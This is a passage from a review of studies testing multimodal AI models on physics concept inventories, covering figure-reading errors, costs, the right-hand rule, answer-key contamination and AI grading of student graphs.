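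- Visual errors, in 32% of replies, are wrong descriptions of the figure. In one item on a circuit, GPT-4o misdescribed the connections 83% of the time.
- Physics errors, in 14%, are wrong statements of a law or of what follows from it.
- Coordination errors occur when the model applies a correct rule wrongly to a particular arrangement, even one that it has described correctly. They were the most common kind, and appeared in 60% of the replies to 11 of the 14 items.

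Many of the coordination errors came from using the right-hand rule. To find the magnetic force on a moving positive charge, a person points the fingers of the right hand along the motion and curls them towards the magnetic field. The thumb then points in the direction of the force. If the charge moves to the right and the field points up the page, the force points out of the page, towards the reader.

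When GPT-4o stated the right-hand rule, it was correct 95% of the time, but in 70% of those cases it then applied the rule wrongly. One reply described a hand with the fingers pointing right and the thumb pointing up the page, and concluded that the fingers would have to curl out of the page. This is a left hand, since the fingers of a right hand would curl into the page. GPT-4o averaged 35% on the seven items that usually call for the rule.

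A person can turn a real hand and see which way it points, while GPT-4o had to work out the direction from words. For such items, describing the figure in words would remove the visual errors but leave the coordination errors, so it helps much more with a simple graph than with a three-dimensional problem.

### Accuracy and cost

By mid-2025, teachers could choose among many multimodal models at very different prices. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025) compared models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on TUG-K, BEMA, the test of quantum graphs, and a test of ray optics. Only two of the 102 items could be answered without a figure. Each model attempted every item ten times. Models could reply that none of the options was correct, but this counted as a wrong answer.

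The table gives some of the results, with the cost of putting all 102 items to the model once.

| Model | All four tests | TUG-K | Ray optics | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.2% | 88.5% | 45.5% | $1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 84.2% | 51.5% | $4.68 |
| o4-mini | 71.5% | 73.5% | 39.5% | $1.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 66.8% | 80.8% | 39.5% | $0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 62.5% | 75.8% | 38.5% | $0.31 |
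| Claude Opus 4 | 57.0% | 68.8% | 38.5% | $4.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.8% | 68.8% | 33.0% | $0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | $0.40 |

More expensive models were not reliably more accurate. Claude Opus 4 cost almost 48 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini and scored three points higher. If 300 students each asked 102 similar questions, o3 would cost about $450 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about $1,400, for nearly the same accuracy. Turning on reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about four points and multiplied its cost by 2.7, because users pay for the tokens a model generates while reasoning. These prices are out of date, but a department can repeat the calculation with current ones.

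The best model also depends on the topic. On BEMA, o4-mini scored highest, at 91.9%, but both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it on kinematics graphs. No model scored much above 50% on ray optics, which requires following light through lenses and mirrors and judging distances and angles.

GPT-4o's score on TUG-K varies with the set-up. It got 50% here, 55% in the study of 35 languages, and 59% in an earlier test through the ChatGPT website. The studies used different model versions, instructions and numbers of runs, so a five-point difference between studies is weak evidence that one model reads graphs better than another.

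### GPT-5 and the graphs among the answer options

In August 2025, GPT-5 Thinking answered 24 of the 26 TUG-K items correctly when Kortemeyer uploaded the whole test as a single document. Both errors were on items that require matching a graph to the graph of its integral (the running total of the area under the first graph).

In the tram example, the position graph is the integral of the velocity graph. While the velocity climbs, the position graph curves upwards, reaching 12 metres at 4 seconds. Once the velocity is steady at 6 m/s, the position graph becomes a straight line, reaching 24 metres at 6 seconds. A test-taker has to work out this shape from the velocity graph and then find it among five small graphs. Misreading any of the six graphs can lead to the wrong choice.

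A single run probably overstated GPT-5's accuracy. Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026), in *AI is ready, but are the students?*, gave GPT-5 each item 60 times. It averaged 84%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, and answered 15 items correctly every time. If the other 11 items were equally hard for it, a single run would get 24 or more items right about one time in seven. The conditions also differed, since Stone and colleagues submitted the items one at a time and asked for two sentences of reasoning. They did not report how much reasoning the model did before it answered.

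Progress was uneven across the test. On one item, the share of correct answers fell from 82% with GPT-4 to 40% with GPT-5, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as options. GPT-4o had a similar problem with a BEMA item that offered six graphs of a voltmeter reading. It always correctly described what the graph should look like but failed to pick the matching one.

### Correcting what the model reads

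In late 2025, models still scored lower on problems with images than on problems in text, though the size of the gap varied with the questions. The older model o4-mini had scored 96% on textbook problems in text and 79% on those with images. In *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education*, Syal, Prince and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on problems from OpenStax, a free online textbook. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 96% on 100 problems in text. On 44 problems that depended on a figure, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%.

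This comparison makes the drop in scores from adding a figure seem more precisely known than it is, because the two sets used different problems and prompts, and some of the models differed too. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro lost few marks on Donaldson and colleagues' diagram questions.

Syal and colleagues then tried to fix the 34 wrong answers. They asked the model to describe the figure, corrected any mistakes about what was visible, such as the direction of an arrow, and told it to solve the problem, without giving any hints about the physics. This fixed 28 of the 34 answers, including all 17 in which the only error was visual, and raised the overall score from 74% to 95%.

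The result suggests that the models could usually solve the problem once they had the right facts. But there was no comparison group in which the models tried again without corrections, and some wrong answers would have changed by chance. The method also requires someone who can already read the figure to transcribe part of it. A physics teacher can supply the corrections, but a student who needs help with the graph may not notice that the model has misread it.

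### The first evidence from 2026 models

Published scores on TUG-K and the other figure-based inventories seem to stop with models from 2025. Those models still had trouble with ray diagrams, circuit layouts, sets of similar graphs, and directions in a picture. For example, GPT-5.2 misread the drone's course in Tufino and colleagues' relativity test. It is unclear whether the leading models of December 2026 have the same weaknesses.

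The nearest evidence comes from having models mark graphs instead of answering questions about them. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) had models mark computer-generated versions of graphs that students might draw. One exercise asks for a position-time graph of a car that drives forward, stops for a few seconds and then reverses. One submission rose to a narrow peak and immediately fell again. GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026, gave it six points out of ten. It correctly withheld the four points for the stop, because a car that only turns round is not at rest for any length of time.

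GPT-5.1 marked distorted graphs of the same motion with velocity on the vertical axis. It gave ten out of ten to a graph with broken and branching lines and damaged axes. Its explanation placed the flat part of the line at zero velocity, which would mean the car had stopped. But a flat line on a velocity graph shows only that the velocity is constant, and the damaged graph had no clear zero line. The exercise indicated what the graph was supposed to show, and GPT-5.1 may have used that to fill in the missing evidence.

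Zammel and colleagues later discussed that graph informally with ChatGPT running GPT-6 Astra. It criticised the unclear zero line but did not mention the broken and branching lines until the researchers pointed them out. This was one conversation, and the marked graphs are selected examples, so neither gives an error rate for GPT-6 Astra. For the set-ups they tested, Zammel and colleagues advise teachers to review every mark, including full marks, before accepting it.

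## Checking whether a right answer is recalled

A model can misread a figure and still choose the right option if it has seen the question before. A model's training text is contaminated if it includes test questions or their answers. The Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which dates from 1992, is especially exposed to contamination. Its distributors ask teachers to keep it private, but Tufino and colleagues note that its items and answer key can be found online.

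Suppose a model can work out 70% of the items on a test and has also memorised the answers to half of all the items. It gets 70% right by reasoning and half of the other 30% from memory, so it scores 85%. It would score 70% on a new test of the same difficulty, but a teacher could not tell this from the 85% alone.

Memory can also help less directly. A model may have learned that questions about a ball on a string usually have an answer containing "tangent", even if it has not stored the letter or wording of the right option. That is harder to call cheating, since students also learn partly by seeing many similar problems.

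### The checks of 2023

Kortemeyer found GPT-3.5's 60% score on the FCI surprisingly good and suspected that the test had been in the training text. To check, Kortemeyer changed the scenario in the last item and reordered its options. ChatGPT still answered correctly, and Kortemeyer concluded that such surface features did not matter.

For that item, the check rules out a memorised answer letter and makes memorised wording unlikely. But if ChatGPT had memorised ten of the 30 answers, a check on one item chosen at random would miss this two times in three. A test-taker guessing among five options would also pass the check one time in five. The score of 18 out of 30 is better evidence against recall, because a program that had memorised the whole key would have scored higher, though ChatGPT could still have memorised part of it.

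West looked for the test in the likely training data instead. OpenAI keeps the exact contents secret, but much of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with a searchable index of sites. West checked the few sites most likely to hold FCI solutions and found none in the index, typically because they required payment. Many of the other copies online were scanned images or PDFs with handwritten notes, which a program collecting text would not have read. Where West did find solutions, they were usually stored apart from the questions, so a model would have been unlikely to connect the two.

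This makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 had memorised the whole FCI. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4, because OpenAI disclosed even less about how it built that model. West could look up only the sites that came to mind, and acknowledged that efforts to keep the test private had not been perfect. Some items are also well known outside the test. Physics teachers have written about the truck and the car for decades, usually giving the correct answer, so a model could have learned that item even if the test was not in its training data.

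When West reworded the questions slightly, GPT-4's answers and GPT-3.5's right answers stayed largely the same, so the models did not depend on the exact wording. But a language model can match a paraphrase to the original, so it might well give a memorised answer even when a rock replaces the steel ball.

A stricter test would reword a question so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the item about two metal balls dropped from a roof, one twice as heavy as the other, the correct answer is that they take about the same time to land. A researcher could keep the description and the style of the options but ask about the balls' kinetic energy on landing. That energy is mass × g × height, so the heavier ball has twice as much. A model relying on memory would still tend to answer "about the same". None of the 2023 checks changed the correct answer in this way.

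The early papers have made the problem worse for later models. West printed several FCI items in full, one of them with all five options, the correct letter and an explanation. Kortemeyer listed the letter ChatGPT chose for every item and discussed ten of its 12 wrong choices. Of the other 20 letters, 18 are correct, so anyone with a copy of the test could reconstruct most of the key. Both papers have been freely available since early 2023 and may be in the training data of models trained after that.

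Even so, results from late 2024 are evidence against the models simply recalling the answer key. The ball-on-a-string item has had the same picture and the same correct letter for many years, yet Babayeva and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1 never chose that letter in ten runs. If either model had memorised the letter, it would have chosen it even after misreading the picture.

### A toy truck and a toy car

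West departed further from the test's wording with a question in which a parent's toy truck lands farther from a table than a toddler's car. GPT-4 attributed the difference to the truck's greater momentum, but mass has no effect on the distance. The truck must have left the table faster.

GPT-4 argued that if both toys get roughly the same push, the heavier one has more momentum. That can be true, but it leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a force of 0.8 newtons pushes each toy 25 cm along a table 75 cm high. Each toy gains 0.2 joules of kinetic energy and then falls for about 0.39 seconds.

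| Toy | Mass | Speed at the edge | Momentum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.1 kg | 2 m/s | 0.2 kg m/s | 0.78 m |
| Truck | 0.4 kg | 1 m/s | 0.4 kg m/s | 0.39 m |

The truck has twice the car's momentum and travels half as far. If the pushes lasted the same time instead of covering the same distance, the truck and car would have equal momentum, and the truck would land even closer.

In the FCI's version, two balls of different mass roll off a table at the same speed. The toy question differs in three ways: it is informal, it works backwards from the distances to the speeds, and the parent suggests a wrong explanation, which a model inclined to agree with its user might accept. Any of these differences could have caused GPT-4's error, so the error doesn't show that GPT-4 had only memorised the FCI's version. GPT-4 also gave better answers to other wordings. Testing every combination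 of the three differences would take eight questions and show which one causes the error.

### Solid spheres and basketballs

Dunlap, Sissons and Widenhorn (2025), in *Descending an inclined plane with a large language model*, varied the wording of a single problem more systematically. They asked GPT-4 about an object released on a slope, changing the object, the verb and the description of the slope. They kept the question short so that it left the model to determine whether the object would roll or slide. This affects the answer because some of a rolling ball's energy goes into spinning, so it reaches the bottom more slowly.

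A student poster from the same project, *Going Down an Incline with ChatGPT* (2024), reports 34 versions with five replies to each, or 170 replies in total. Their wording included "solid sphere" and "hollow sphere", "rolling" and "sliding", and "wooden ramp" and "no-slip ramp".

*Analyzing the responses of GPT-4 to permutations of a standard mechanics problem* (Widenhorn, Sissons and Dunlap, 2024) reports that GPT-4 chose rolling much less often for a basketball than for a solid sphere, although a basketball also rolls down a slope. A likely explanation is that "solid sphere" is a standard term in textbook problems about rolling, while "basketball" is not. Overall, nearly half of GPT-4's replies agreed with those of experts. Twenty introductory students also differed from the experts, but in different places.

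GPT-4 generally did not state the assumptions behind its answer, even when the answer was correct. It also usually failed to point out contradictions in the question. For instance, a question about a sphere sliding down a no-slip ramp contradicts itself, and a good teacher would say so before calculating anything. The researchers thought that further instructions could fix both faults, but a student who needs help with the problem is unlikely to know which instructions to add.

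These results suggest that GPT-4 was doing something between memorising an item and understanding the physics. It had not memorised the answer to a question the researchers had just made up, but a familiar phrase could still determine which solution it gave. GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning effort showed the same weakness when it treated a basketball on a ramp as sliding.

### A second version of the Force Concept Inventory

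The most direct way to measure contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one and give both to the same model. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) did the first half of this in *From Intuition to Understanding*, writing 30 new questions on the same concepts as the FCI for an experiment on learning with a fallible chatbot. Over five runs, GPT-4o averaged 59% on these questions when a physics doctoral student described the images in words, and 49% when it was given the images.

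Weijers and colleagues did not give GPT-4o the original FCI, but Babayeva and colleagues did, and it averaged 77% with the original figures. The gap of 28 points looks like strong evidence of contamination. Part of it may only mean that the new test is harder, and the students' scores give a rough way to allow for that. Those in the control group, who discussed the history of physics with the chatbot instead of their mistakes, averaged 51.5% on the new test and 62.7% on the original. Taking away their difference leaves

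(77 − 49) − (62.7 − 51.5) = 28 − 11.2 ≈ 17 points

Harder images can't explain all of this. GPT-4o answered the 13 new questions without images correctly in 44 of 65 replies (68%). In Babayeva and colleagues' runs, it made no mistakes on the 19 original items that can be solved without a picture.

I would still not attribute the 17-point gap to memory, because the instructions may explain much of it. Weijers and colleagues told the model to begin its reply with a letter and explain afterwards, so GPT-4o had to answer before doing any working. That rule would affect a reasoning model's score less. The researchers later tried one, and it scored 83% on the new questions. (The model is given as o3 in their text but o3-mini in a caption.) The comparison with students is also imperfect, because they had taken the original test about two months earlier, though without seeing the answers.

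Giving both tests to one model with identical instructions would take little effort and settle most of this. The model would need to have been trained before Weijers and colleagues put the new questions online.

### A test that no model had seen

The 21-item relativity test that Tufino and colleagues gave to three models is the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, developed at the University of Trento. It asks how the same motion looks to observers who are moving or accelerating. It covers everyday speeds, so it does not involve Einstein's theory. When the models were tested, neither the questions nor the answers had appeared online in any form. The article introducing the test came out in early 2026, after all three models' training cutoffs.

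The researchers submitted the questions as screenshots, with 30 runs per question, and collected 1,890 replies from the three models. Each model had to describe the picture, reason through the physics, and then give the letter of its answer. The 267 students used for comparison had taken the test on paper after a course on the material.

| Test-taker | Average score | Questions always right | Questions right less than half the time |
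|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 85% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 86% | 11 | 2 |
| Students | 62% | 0 | 7 |

Both Gemini models had reasoning on, so the fair comparison is with GPT-5.2's score with reasoning on, 85% or 86%. Most of GPT-5.2's apparent deficit comes from the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter and faster of the two Gemini models, did at least as well as Gemini 3 Pro on every question.

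All three models answered 11 of the questions correctly nearly every time, including one that only 30% of students got right. Memory of the test cannot explain these answers, so they are much stronger evidence than any of the checks from 2023.

### The drone and the boat

In one of the questions that the models failed, Roberto sits on a bridge and watches Alice pass on a boat moving along the river at constant speed. As she passes, a drone takes off from one bank and flies at constant speed to the point directly opposite. The task is to compare the drone's speed as measured by Alice with its speed as measured by Roberto.

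Suppose the drone crosses at 4 m/s and the boat moves at 3 m/s. From the boat, the drone appears to move across the river at 4 m/s and backwards along it at 3 m/s, so Alice measures

√(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s

The sum under the square root is always larger than the square of the drone's own speed, so Alice measures the greater speed. Most of the students chose this answer, but GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, chose "impossible to determine" every time.

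That answer is correct for a different picture. The drawing shows the river in perspective, which makes the drone's path look diagonal on the page, and GPT-5.2 took the slant to be real. If the drone also moves along the river at speed b, in the same direction as the boat, Alice measures

√(4² + (b − 3)²) instead of Roberto's √(4² + b²)

Alice's figure is the larger one if b is below 1.5 m/s and the smaller one if b is above that, so nobody could tell which figure is larger without the actual speeds.

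With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 answered correctly in two of 30 runs at medium effort and four of 30 at high effort. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 28 runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 12. Gemini 3 Pro chose "impossible to determine" in another 12 runs and answered that Alice measures the smaller speed in the other six. Four of those six responses also included the made-up premise that boats in physics problems are generally slower than drones.

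A model that had memorised the answer key would have chosen the correct letter no matter how badly it misread the drawing. Difficulty with reading drawings can therefore go unnoticed on an old test but show up on a new one.

### Water on a slope

Tufino and colleagues marked every reply, right or wrong, on its description of the picture, its physics, and whether the chosen letter followed from the reasoning. Two of them separately marked 180 of GPT-5.2's replies and agreed on 538 of 540 judgements. One person then marked the rest. All of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which was also the main cause of the other models' errors.

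Two questions concern the surface of the water in a container that slides down a slope. Without friction, the surface settles parallel to the slope. With friction, the container accelerates less, and the surface tilts back towards the horizontal:

tilt of the surface = tilt of the slope − arctan μ

where μ is the coefficient of friction, the ratio of the friction to the force pressing the container against the slope. On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.2, the surface tilts by 30 − 11.3 = 18.7 degrees.

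The question with friction was the only one that was hard for all three models. Gemini 3 Flash answered it correctly in 57% of runs, Gemini 3 Pro in 33% and GPT-5.2 in 3%, while 39% of the students got it right. GPT-5.2's one correct answer was a false positive. Its solution made the surface steeper than the slope itself, which is impossible, and then reached the right option by misreading the picture.

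On the question without friction, both Gemini models were right every time, but Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of its 30 replies and Pro in 25. They had misread one of the wrong options, so the mistake didn't affect their answers. A new test rules out memory as the source of a right answer, but the answer may still be based on a misreading.

Tufino and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that more reasoning corrects errors in physics but not errors in reading a picture. GPT-5.2's errors on the question without friction were mostly visual, yet its score rose from 7% with reasoning off to 60% at medium effort and 90% at high effort. The drone question fits the conclusion much better.

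Scores on individual questions also changed considerably between versions and settings. Tufino and colleagues' preprint of the study includes a repeat at a higher temperature, with Gemini 3.1 Pro replacing the withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro. The share of correct runs rose from 13% to 100% on one question and fell from 40% to 17% on the drone question. A weakness that a teacher finds in one version may therefore not last into the next.

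### Wrong answers that students seldom choose

On this test, models mostly did not favour the same wrong options as students. They would be expected to if they had learned their mistakes from students' writing. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 made at least one error on 11 of the 21 questions, and its most common wrong answer matched the students' on four of those 11. Each question had three or four wrong options, so chance alone would give about three matches.

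The mismatch is clearest on the questions where the model did worst. On all six questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong in at least 40% of runs, its most common wrong answer differed from the students'. On the frictionless water question, it chose one wrong option in 93% of runs, while the students' most common wrong answer was a different option, chosen by 30% of them. This adds to doubts about whether models share students' misconceptions, at least for models of this generation on questions with pictures.

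Tufino and colleagues found that models' errors cluster on one option. They support this with a statistical test of how widely each group's answers spread over the options, in which all three models' answers were significantly less spread out. But the test includes correct answers, and a model that is right 30 times out of 30 has no spread, so the result partly reflects the models' higher scores.

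The students answered in Italian and the models in English, which could change how attractive an option looks. GPT-5.2's trouble with the single word "comoving" shows how large an effect wording can have. Tufino and colleagues therefore treat the comparison of individual wrong options as exploratory.

### What an unpublished test can settle

The Trento results show that models from late 2025 could answer most questions on a mechanics concept test they had not seen before. They do not show how much memory adds to FCI scores. Measuring that would require giving the same models both tests under the same conditions, and even then the tests differ in their topics and kinds of drawing.

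The study also cannot separate reasoning from familiarity with similar problems. The questions were new, but the physics is standard textbook material. Crossing a river is a stock example for adding velocities, and a model has probably been trained on hundreds of versions with boats and swimmers. Tufino and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the high scores. Familiarity also helps students who have done the homework, and most teachers would be content with a student who can apply a familiar method to a new situation. Testing whether a model can manage without a familiar method requires problems in which the usual one fails.

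Reporting on an unpublished test also makes some of it public. Tufino and colleagues print two of the questions in their article, including the one about the drone, and list the correct letters for all 21. They have also put online the models' raw replies, which describe the pictures and work through the physics. They hope others will repeat the test to track progress. But if a model trained on text from after May 2026 scores higher, part of the improvement could be recall. A clean comparison will require new questions, or at least reordered options and redrawn scenes.
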